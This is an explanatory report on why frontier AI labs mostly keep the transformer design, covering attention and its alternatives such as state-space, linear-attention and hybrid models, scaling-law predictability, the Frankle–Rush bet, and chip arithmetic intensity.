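# Why frontier AI labs rarely adopt new architectures, and what that means for safety

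## What a new architecture is, and what the leading models use

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations the network has and how they connect. The architecture doesn't include the training data, the training method or the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), so two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Other researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, but frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have mostly kept the transformer's basic design and changed its parts. This report calls that tendency architectural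 conservatism. It matters for safety because much of interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, was developed around this design.

### One token's way through a transformer

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. In the text "The capital of France is", the last token is "is", and its vector passes through a stack of layers. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model (anyone can download the weights) from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 61 layers, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a running survey of published designs.

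Attention comes first. The layer multiplies the vector for "is" by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value, and it does the same for the four tokens before it. It then multiplies the query of "is" with the key of each token so far, to get one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In a well-trained model "capital" and "France" might get large weights here, so that information about them ends up in the vector for "is". With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

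softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key, and dividing by its root keeps the scores in a workable range. A layer runs many of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices; these are its attention heads.

The feed-forward network comes second. It multiplies each token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original size. It passes no information between tokens, but the feed-forward networks usually hold a large share of the model's weights.

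Each step adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector for "is" becomes a running sum of the layers' contributions. This sum is called the residual stream. Since every layer takes its input from the stream and adds to it, the stream is a convenient place for researchers to see what a model has computed so far, and many interpretability methods use it this way.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and starts again. The same loop produces a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so each token of reasoning becomes input for the next. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The usual measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law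 is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the model's size, its data or its training compute.

### Why long texts are expensive

To write a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These never change, because no token's vector depends on later text, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. The new token needs only one new query per head, but the model must still compare that query with every stored key. The number of comparisons per head therefore grows with the length of the text, from a thousand at the thousandth token to a million at the millionth.

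Full attention requires n(n+1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text a thousand times as long needs about a million times as many comparisons. Most proposals for a new architecture start from this quadratic growth.

In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey from the Technical University of Munich, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) give the computation in a transformer layer as on the order of n²d + nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the vectors. The second term covers the matrix multiplications that each token needs regardless of the other tokens, and it dominates until n grows well past d. Quadratic attention was therefore a minor problem when models handled a few pages, but it became a serious one once they had to handle whole code bases. Memory is also a problem,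 because the KV cache grows in proportion to the text and the chip must reread all of it for every token the model writes.

### The alternatives

Recurrent models are older than the transformer. They store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state and update it token by token, so the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. The classic versions trained slowly because each step required the result of the one before. State-space models, which use mathematics from control theory, keep the fixed-size state but can be trained in parallel. The best known is Mamba (2023), in which the way the state is updated depends on the incoming token.

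Linear attention reaches a similar design by modifying standard attention. It drops the softmax, or replaces it with a simpler function that acts on queries and keys separately. The model can then compute (QKᵀ)V as Q(KᵀV), where the matrix KᵀV stays the same size however long the text is. It can add each new token's contribution to this matrix and discard the token's key and value. Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet also have rules for fading and overwriting old entries.

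All of these designs trade memory capacity for efficiency. A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, and Fichtl and colleagues collect proofs that such models cannot reliably copy or look up arbitrary items from a long input, though even shallow transformers can.

Sparse attention keeps keys, values and softmax but compares each query with only some of the earlier tokens. Some designs fix the selection in advance. In Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, five out of every six layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, while the sixth attends to all earlier tokens. In other designs, the model learns which tokens to select.

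Hybrid models combine a few full-attention layers, which can look up anything earlier in the text, with layers that use less compute and memory. MiniMax-01, from the Chinese company MiniMax, uses full attention in one layer out of eight and linear attention in the rest. Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, needs 4 gigabytes of KV cache for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 for a comparable transformer.

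Mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, called experts, and leaves attention unchanged. A small router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and uses nine at a time, so it processes each token with only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights.

Two other ideas change the loop that produces text. A text diffusion model starts from a passage of masked or random tokens and revises all positions together over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. In latent reasoning, also called neuralese, the model does many steps of reasoning in its internal vectors, for instance by feeding the last layer's vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. Nobody can read those steps the way they can read a chain of thought.

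### Three sizes of change

These proposals differ greatly in scope. Some swap one part of the model, some replace attention, and some change how the model generates or reasons. It makes little sense to ask whether labs adopt "new architectures" without saying which of these three kinds of change is meant.

Swapped parts are common. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and the open models of 2025, designers replaced the normalisation step (which keeps the numbers in a vector from growing or shrinking too far), the way of marking a token's position and the non-linear function in the feed-forward network. They also changed how attention heads store their keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which shrinks the KV cache. Of the 101 published designs that Raschka tallied in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 65 use grouped-query attention or a close relative. Raschka still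 finds GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 surprisingly similar in structure. Mixture of experts also counts as a swapped part, although it touches most of a model's weights, because it leaves the residual stream, attention and the writing loop unchanged. Sparse attention is one of the larger changes that still count as swapped parts, since it keeps the attention mechanism and reduces only the set of tokens it attends to.

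Recurrent, state-space and linear-attention layers replace attention. Diffusion and latent reasoning change how the model generates or reasons, and can do so without changing any of its layers. The largest change in behaviour therefore need not come from the largest change in the network's structure.

Some recent models fit the division badly. The most important is Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to the launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's model brand. In a statement on the design, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 carried as *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot says the model uses linear attention and full attention at a ratio of three to one. With only one full-attention layer in four, it is unclear whether the model is still a transformer.

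Written definitions differ on what counts as a new architecture. On Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet play money, whoever opens a question has to spell out its terms. The question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* defines a transformer as any network in which attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, and it counts linear attention as attention. Kimi K3 is a transformer by that definition. Another question, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, counts text diffusion and a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as new architectures, but not mixture of experts. Kimi K3 could also count as a new architecture under those terms. Fichtl and colleagues list hybrids among the alternatives to the transformer.

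The label is less useful than a description of what changed. A model with Mamba layers in the same three places out of four would fail the majority test, although those layers do much the same job as linear attention. Kimi K3 still has feed-forward networks (in the form of experts) and generates one token at a time. A quarter of its layers can still access all earlier tokens, while the rest no longer keep a growing cache. "Hybrid" is the accurate word for Kimi K3 because it replaces only part of its attention.

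Kimi K3 also uses an attention-like step to combine the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, where the standard design adds them up. Moonshot calls this Attention Residuals. It swaps only one part of the model, but the change may not be minor, because that part is the residual stream, which many interpretability methods take as their starting point.

GLM-5.4, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, is another borderline case. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, it sends each token through layers 27 to 54 twice, which makes 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers. All its parts are familiar, but the loop adds about a third more internal computation between one written token and the next, which is a short step toward latent reasoning. One fixed repeat in a model that still writes in text is far from many-step reasoning in vectors, so it seems fair to count GLM-5.4 among the swapped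 parts for now. If the model itself could vary the number of repeats, it would be harder to classify.

### How rare is rare?

Labs often swap parts of an architecture, so the claim that they rarely adopt new architectures is false if swapped parts count. If only replacements for attention count, the claim was a fair description of the leading models until late 2025 but has since become doubtful. It holds best for generation and reasoning, because the leading designs that labs have published still use some kind of attention and still write one token at a time.

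The best single piece of evidence is the survey by Fichtl and colleagues. They checked the leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In July 2025 they found one hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, in the top twenty of one leaderboard. In October 2025 they found no model in the top ten that was known to be a hybrid or to do without full attention. They concluded that the alternatives would not compete at the frontier for the foreseeable future.

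That forecast was soon out of date. By the time they updated the survey in May 2026, hybrids had entered the top five of the leaderboard for web development and the top twenty for text. Open-weight labs had adopted hybrids at about the same time. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 as hybrids, along with Kimi Linear, a smaller model that Moonshot released in the autumn of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following July, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, described it as "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear. So at least one lab took a replacement for attention from a side project to its flagship model in less than a year.

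This evidence is weakest for the models that matter most, those at the very top of the leaderboards, because they are mostly closed and the survey could count only models with published designs. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 called the model "Transformer-style" and gave no further details of its architecture, not even its size. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described a transformer with mixture of experts but left out the number of layers and the type of attention. Since then, a closed lab could have put linear attention into most of its model's layers without any outsider being able to tell.

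Outsiders have only indirect evidence of what the leading closed models use. Raschka's tally lists OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and xAI's Grok 2.5, a former flagship whose weights the company later released, under grouped-query attention, which suggests that these labs were building fairly ordinary transformers at the time. Neither model is strong evidence of what the same labs train now. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models and writes Interconnects, put the chance that one of the three leading closed models contains recurrent layers at about 50%, and called this a "total guess".

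Hiring gives a hint of a lab's intentions. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors and a co-lead of Google's Gemini, left for OpenAI to head its architecture research, according to *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. The appointment shows only that OpenAI thinks architecture research is worth a senior post. The report presents the move as part of a race to develop the transformer's successor, but Shazeer may just as well spend his time on better parts for the transformer.

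### A wager on the question

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech made a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still have the best results in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against it. Manifold's market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, quotes the full proposition, which does not define "Transformer-like". One user complained that the wager's own website gave no further details.

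Rush explained his side of the bet in a podcast interview with Potts (2022). He had been impressed by an early state-space model called S4. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years and gloomily concluded that nothing important had, because code from 2017 would still look much like current code. He took the bet because he was optimistic about exploration and hoped somebody in a small lab would come up with something radically new. But he expected to lose, because very large training runs need years of planning and he thought people would not risk major changes in them.

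The terms have since needed some interpretation. A Manifold user reported that Rush, when asked, said a mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion, Rush was unsure. He said a diffusion model made mostly of self-attention blocks might or might not count, and that he would have to talk to Frankle. Another Manifold user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but neither Rush nor Frankle has answered on that page.

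Forecasters have favoured Frankle, but by very different margins. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on another site, Metaculus (2024), put his chances at 98% on a nearly identical question. The Manifold market put them at 64% in April 2026. Hybrids rose on the leaderboards between those dates, which may explain some of the gap, but both groups of forecasters are small, and a play-money market gives only a rough estimate.

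Frankle looks likely to win the bet, which has less than a month to run. The strongest published challengers are hybrids. A model that uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and a related mechanism in the rest is "Transformer-like" by any ordinary reading. For Rush to win, the two would have to agree on a much stricter reading, or a closed lab would have to reveal that its best model no longer uses attention.

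## Why labs want results they can predict at scale

Labs know from experience how a transformer's loss falls as the model grows, and they know much less about how a new design will behave. The argument that this keeps them with the transformer runs as follows:

1. A frontier training run costs too much to repeat.
2. Labs therefore choose designs on the evidence of much smaller runs.
3. Small runs predict large ones well for the transformer and poorly for a new design.
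4. A new design must therefore offer a large gain to be worth the risk.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI worked hard on methods that behave predictably across sizes because extensive tuning of the model itself is "not feasible" for a run as large as GPT-4's. Tuning here means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) calls the cost of this search prohibitive for models with trillions of parameters. OpenAI was writing about tuning, but we can reasonably infer the same about the choice of architecture, since a lab that can't afford to try five settings at full size can't afford to try five architectures either.

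The argument is weak where it relies on small runs misleading labs about new designs, because this happens only with some designs and some kinds of test, and labs can reduce the problem.

### The scaling-law formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. A simple formula fitted the loss, provided the model had the best size for its compute budget:

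L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the pretraining loss, and C is the training compute, counted in FLOP (single operations such as an addition or a multiplication). C₀ is a constant that sets the height of the curve and depends on how the software splits text into tokens. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues measured it at about 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

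Many later fits add a floor:

L(C) = a·C^−α + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, a floor that no model can get below because text is never fully predictable. The other term, a·C^−α, is the reducible loss, with the constant a replacing the earlier C₀. Including the floor changes the exponent considerably. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published values and finds that nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05, while the reducible loss in Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study, falls with an exponent of about 0.154.

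One scaling curve can describe many transformers because their loss depends little on their exact shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A different architecture may have a curve with a different constant and a different exponent, and a single small run can't show how much of a difference in loss comes from each.

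### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, the old design's reducible loss is 1.00·x^−0.050 and the new design's is 0.97·x^−0.045, where x is the training compute divided by 10²⁰ FLOP. The new design has a lower loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its loss falls more slowly as compute increases.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old design | New design | New compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
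| 10¹⁸ | 1.259 | 1.193 | 5.2% better |
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | 0.970 | 3.0% better |
| 10²² | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.7% better |
| 10²⁴ | 0.631 | 0.641 | 1.6% worse |
| 10²⁶ | 0.501 | 0.521 | 3.9% worse |

The curves cross where x^0.005 = 1/0.97, which gives x ≈ 442, or about 4.4×10²² FLOP. In a test at 10²⁰ FLOP, the new design is clearly better, because the old one would need 1.84 times the compute to match it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the old design reaches the new one's loss with about 46% of the compute. A lab that chose the new design based on the small test would waste more than half the compute in an expensive run.

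A lab that tested at several sizes would notice the lead shrinking, but to predict where the curves cross, it would have to measure their slopes very precisely. If the exponents differed by 0.0025 instead of 0.005, the crossing would move from 4.4×10²² to about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, and the lead in the example shrinks by only 0.036 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Repeating the runs would average out some of that noise, but it would take more compute.

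### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known case of using small training runs to predict the result of a large one. OpenAI fitted the formula with a floor to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, the team predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate.

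The team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI added that some abilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on a task on which results had worsened as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

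This is one success that a lab chose to publish, and labs have little reason to publish forecasts that failed. Small runs have also misled people about the transformer. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to use most of any extra compute for larger models and little of it for more text. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes the mistake partly to the small size of the early models. It estimates that correcting it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023, if developers had really been following the old advice. But the mistake was about how to divide a transformer's compute between model size and data, and the transformer's loss kept falling smoothly either way.

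### Designs that change places as they grow

A small or narrow test can hide a large difference between architectures. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, training both on the same text in passages of the same length. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later tokens. A comparison using only very short passages would have missed the difference.

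Gundlach and colleagues, mainly at MIT, measured how this difference changes with compute. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same loss. They trained transformers and LSTMs with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating their curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

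They also built a "retro" transformer, which undid four later changes: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Its curve had almost the same exponent as the modern transformer's, so these small changes shifted the curve without tilting it, while the step from recurrence to attention tilted it. A small test ranks designs correctly at every size if a change only shifts the curve, but the ranking may flip if the change tilts it.

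Researchers call an efficiency gain scale-dependent when its size changes with the amount of training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, compared with an LSTM at that year's compute. They attribute 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which are scale-dependent. Their estimates rest on a long extrapolation from tiny models, and they concede that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as thoroughly as transformers have been.

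Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design might also do worse than the old one in small runs but better in large ones, the reverse of the invented example. A lab that screens ideas with small runs would reject that design and never learn of its mistake.

In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained over 100 models, including the plain transformer and a wide range of alternatives. The models had between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on the same text with the same software, then fine-tuned them on language tests. The plain transformer was often not the best at a given size, but its pretraining loss and test results improved fastest with compute. Its loss fell by 8.4% between the base size (about 220 million parameters) and the large size (about 740 million), compared with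 only 2.7% for Performer, an early linear-attention model.

One pair of designs did change places as the models grew. The Evolved Transformer, whose layers came from an automated search, beat the plain transformer on the SuperGLUE language tests at the two smallest sizes, by 57.1 to 56.9 and 66.2 to 65.3. It lost by 70.5 to 74.0 at the base size and by 78.3 to 81.5 among models of two to three billion parameters.

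Tay and colleagues concluded from results like these that new designs are risky at scale, which "might explain" why the leading language models of the time were fairly plain transformers. They advised caution about committing an expensive run to a model that drastically changes attention. Here researchers at a lab make nearly the whole argument themselves, but they were guessing at other teams' motives, and they wrote in 2022. Their Performer results are weak evidence about Gated DeltaNet or the other linear-attention layers in current hybrids.

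Their data also show why labs shouldn't trust slopes too much. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a lower slope for pretraining loss against compute than even Performer, 0.23 against 0.25. Tay and colleagues noted that they had scaled up the largest Switch model badly and told readers to discount it. A lab that had gone by the slope alone would have rejected mixture of experts, which has since become a standard part of frontier models.

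### Improvements that did not travel

Many proposed architecture changes fail even in small models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one code base, trained each with the same settings, and compared it with a plain transformer of 223 million parameters. Most did not help. Those that did were mostly minor changes, such as a better activation function, or made the model bigger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same code base.

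Errors in reimplementing the techniques could have produced this result, so the team wrote to the inventors of 12 of them. Six replied, all confirming that the new version was correct. To test whether poor settings were the cause, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the plain transformer's 2.182. This is a single case, but it suggests that a lab may have to do a lot of work before it can tell a bad design from a badly tuned one.

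Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 modifications in a model of 1.2 billion parameters and scored each on 12 language benchmarks. Only two produced improvements that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many ideas at once. One of the two was HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation steps. When they tried it at 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts, between training steps 2,800 and 3,500.

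At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, so the smaller runs had correctly indicated that each one helped. But those runs were of little use for choosing the best. Softpick, which sets low attention weights to exactly zero, fell from first place at 1.2 billion parameters to sixth, and a combination that had been seventh came first. Most of these scores come from single runs, so some of the differences in rank may be due to chance.

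Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe for every method, which puts unusual designs at a disadvantage. Their results suggest that this matters. One of the clear failures was Attention Residuals, a replacement for the plain residual stream. It scored about 6 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and nearly 7 below at 3 billion. Moonshot nevertheless uses it in its flagship model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Perhaps the method helps only in very large models, or only with Moonshot's own version and settings. Either way, a lab that relied on the Tencent test would have rejected it.

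### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, causes more trouble than any other hyperparameter. If it is too low, the lab wastes compute, and if it is too high, training breaks down. The best value also changes with model size. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way and found that the best learning rate was 0.003 at a width of 256, 0.001 at 512 and 0.0003 at 1,024. The best rate for the smallest model was therefore ten times too high for the largest.

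Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, is the best-known remedy. It ties the starting weights and the learning rate to the width of the model, so that one training step changes the weights by about the same proportion in a narrow model as in a wide one. The best base value then stays the same across widths. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, it was 1.0 at all three widths. A lab can therefore build a narrow copy of its planned model, search for good settings there and use them in the full-sized one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes such a search on a copy of GPT-3 only 256 units wide, with the resulting settings used in a version with 6.7 billion parameters. The first attempt at the larger run broke down frequently.

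*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the method beyond width to deeper models, larger batches and longer training, and reports a small penalty when the settings come from a model of only about 50 million parameters. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points to evidence that the benefit comes mainly early in training and that long runs need further adjustments.

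This favours the transformer, because people worked out the rules for it first. The theory behind μP covers only networks made of certain operations, and three operations in a Mamba block fall outside it. Even a modest redesign can stop settings from transferring. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that settings did not transfer in nGPT, a transformer variant that normalises differently. They transferred almost perfectly once the researchers derived new scaling rules for it.

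The outlook for hybrids is better than the theory suggests. Seo and colleagues applied ordinary μP to several mixtures of attention and Mamba layers, with widths from 256 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters. The best learning rate for the small model was also the best, or very nearly the best, for the large one. The same held for Nemotron-H, a design Nvidia uses in production. Ordinary μP also did better than a set of rules that other researchers had derived for state-space models. This is direct evidence against the claim that new designs are unpredictable. But most of the test runs were short and they tested only the learning rate, so they don't establish how a hybrid's loss will compare with a transformer's at frontier scale. According to Seo and colleagues, companies that train production hybrids still generally retune them at each size.

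### The case for cheap tests

Scaling laws can also be used to argue against caution. If a lab can predict a large run from small ones, it can do so for any architecture. It can train the new design at several small sizes, fit a curve, and compare it with the old design's curve at the target size. The GPT-4 forecast used runs of at most a ten-thousandth of the final compute, so ten such runs would add at most a thousandth. In the invented example, a lab that did this well would see that the curves cross and reject the new design after using little compute.

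Labs probably have the old curves already. Davidson, an outsider who says he is guessing, suggests that AI companies measure their progress by estimating from such curves how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In his example, a 2026 model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as the 2025 methods would have with 10²⁶, so the new methods are about three times as efficient.

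This plan can mislead a lab because the curves track loss, and two designs with the same loss can have very different skills. Three of the models Tay and colleagues tested ended pretraining with the same loss, 1.61. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the plain transformer scored 86.4, the Funnel Transformer (which shortens the text as it passes through the layers) scored 79.8, and MLP-Mixer (which has no attention in the part that reads the input) scored 57.3.

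Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in smaller changes. When they replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, a function that scores each token separately, the loss rose by only 2.4% but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. The mismatch was concentrated in changes to attention, while loss and accuracy agreed for changes to the residual stream. Loss is still a fair guide in general. Across the variants that Fedus and colleagues trained, it correlated strongly with performance on SuperGLUE. It seems to be least reliable for changes to attention, which most proposed architectures replace.

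Small models can't do many of the things that labs care about, so testing skills as well as loss doesn't fully solve the problem. If a small model solves no hard problems, its score can't show which design would solve more of them at larger scale. MiniMax, for instance, reported that the deficits of its hybrid appeared only at larger scale. HybridNorm showed that training failures can also appear only then. A serious test of a new attention mechanism therefore needs some fairly large models, and small runs are useful mainly for ruling out designs that are clearly worse.

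### Predictability as a product of engineering

Some people who train large models think a design scales predictably only after its builders have fixed the problems holding it back. These include signals that fade across many layers, numbers that grow until training fails, an unsuitable optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), bad settings, poor data, and bugs that do little harm in a small model but ruin a large one. While any of these limits the model, extra compute helps little, and a curve fitted to small runs may not predict larger ones. Once they are fixed, the loss falls smoothly until the next problem appears.

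On this view, the transformer's neat curves are partly the result of years of repairs. Nobody has yet done the same work for a new design, so its early results reflect both the merits of the idea and problems that someone could fix. nGPT fits this view well, since its settings began to carry over once somebody had worked out the right rules. The view also explains why a change that doesn't improve the loss in small runs can still be worth making, since it may prevent a failure that occurs only in larger models.

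This means the gap between old and new designs comes from how much work people have put into them, which is less permanent than a flaw in the designs themselves. Any single lab still has a good reason to wait, because the first lab to scale up a new architecture pays to fix its problems, while competitors can copy whatever it publishes.

### How large the gain has to be

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how efficient a new design must be to be worth trying. Suppose it would reach the old design's loss with 1/g of the compute, but has a probability p of failing, after which the lab must train the old design anyway. If the old run uses 1 unit of compute, trying the new design uses 1/g + p units on average. This saves compute only if g is greater than 1/(1 − p). The new design must therefore be more than about 1.11 times as efficient as the old one if the chance of failure is 10%,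 and more than twice as efficient if it is 50%.

In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, most individual changes since 2017 brought less than a twofold gain. Gains of that size justify a change only if the risk is low, as it is for a new activation function that a lab has already tried in many small models. They rarely justify an untested replacement for attention. The calculation leaves out the months lost to a failed run, which raise the gain needed to justify a change, and the option of stopping a bad run early, which lowers it. It also counts only the cost of training, while most replacements for attention aim mainly to make long texts cheaper to process.

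## How chips and software favour the transformer

Labs pay for time on chips, and chips carry out some operations far faster than others, so a design that needs fewer operations isn't always cheaper to run. People often merge two explanations of why this helps the transformer. The first is fit, meaning that the transformer consists mostly of operations that current chips do well. The second is lock-in, meaning that labs, chip makers and programmers have invested so much in the transformer that switching would be expensive even if another design were better.

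If the transformer's advantage comes from its fit with current chips, a rival should stay slower on the same chip however much engineers improve its software, but do better on a chip with a different balance between calculation and memory. If the advantage comes from lock-in, the rival should catch up on the same chip once it has good software, and companies that control both their chips and their software should switch first. A rival may also lose because it is a worse model, regardless of hardware.

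### Arithmetic intensity

A chip's speed is limited by how many operations it can do per second and how many bytes it can move per second between its main memory and the circuits that calculate. The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations it does per byte moved. The chip maker Graphcore describes it in *Delving deep into modern computer vision models* as a measure of how often a chip can reuse data.

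Nvidia lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers for the H100, a chip from 2022. That figure assumes sparsity, meaning that half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, according to Nvidia's 2024 datasheet, so the realistic maximum is about 989 trillion. The chip can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its memory, so a computation must do about 295 operations per byte to use the chip's full speed.

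Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² results needs n multiplications and about n additions. The chip must read two matrices and write one, which in 16-bit numbers comes to 6n² bytes if it moves each number only once. The chip therefore does n/3 operations per byte moved, or about 1,365 for a width of 4,096. That is more than four times what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

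A simple recurrence multiplies each number in its state by a fixed factor and adds a number from the new token. This takes two operations per number. Even if the state and the factor stay on the chip, the chip must read 2 bytes and write 2 bytes, so the intensity is 0.5 operations per byte. The H100 would run at about 0.2% of its top speed. It reaches that speed only on special circuits for matrix multiplication, which this recurrence can't use. But even the ordinary 32-bit circuits, which do 67 trillion operations a second, need 20 operations per byte to run at full speed.

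Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, has much faster memory, but its calculation speed has grown even more for small number formats:

| Chip and number format | Operations per second (trillions) | Bytes per second (trillions) | Operations needed per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989.5 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 |
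| Rubin, 4-bit (training) | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 |

Lower-precision numbers also take up fewer bytes, so the intensity of the matrix multiplication rises to 2,731 at 8 bits and 5,461 at 4 bits, about three times what Rubin needs in each case. The intensity of the recurrence reaches 1 at 8 bits and 2 at 4 bits, about 0.1% of what Rubin needs.

Real recurrent models also contain large matrix multiplications, and careful programming can keep more of their data on the chip, so the gap between whole models is much smaller. Still, the number of operations can be a poor guide to speed. Graphcore gives an example from computer vision, where depthwise convolutions need much less calculation than ordinary ones but move almost as much data. They run poorly on graphics chips (GPUs), and models that use them have seen limited use in large-scale training.

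### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The transformer fits these chips well during training and while processing a prompt, because it handles many tokens at once and reuses each weight for all of them. When it generates an answer for one user, the chip must fetch the weights again for every token. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is only about 1 operation per byte. Servers therefore generate answers for many users at once. With 300 users, they can use each weight 300 times per fetch.

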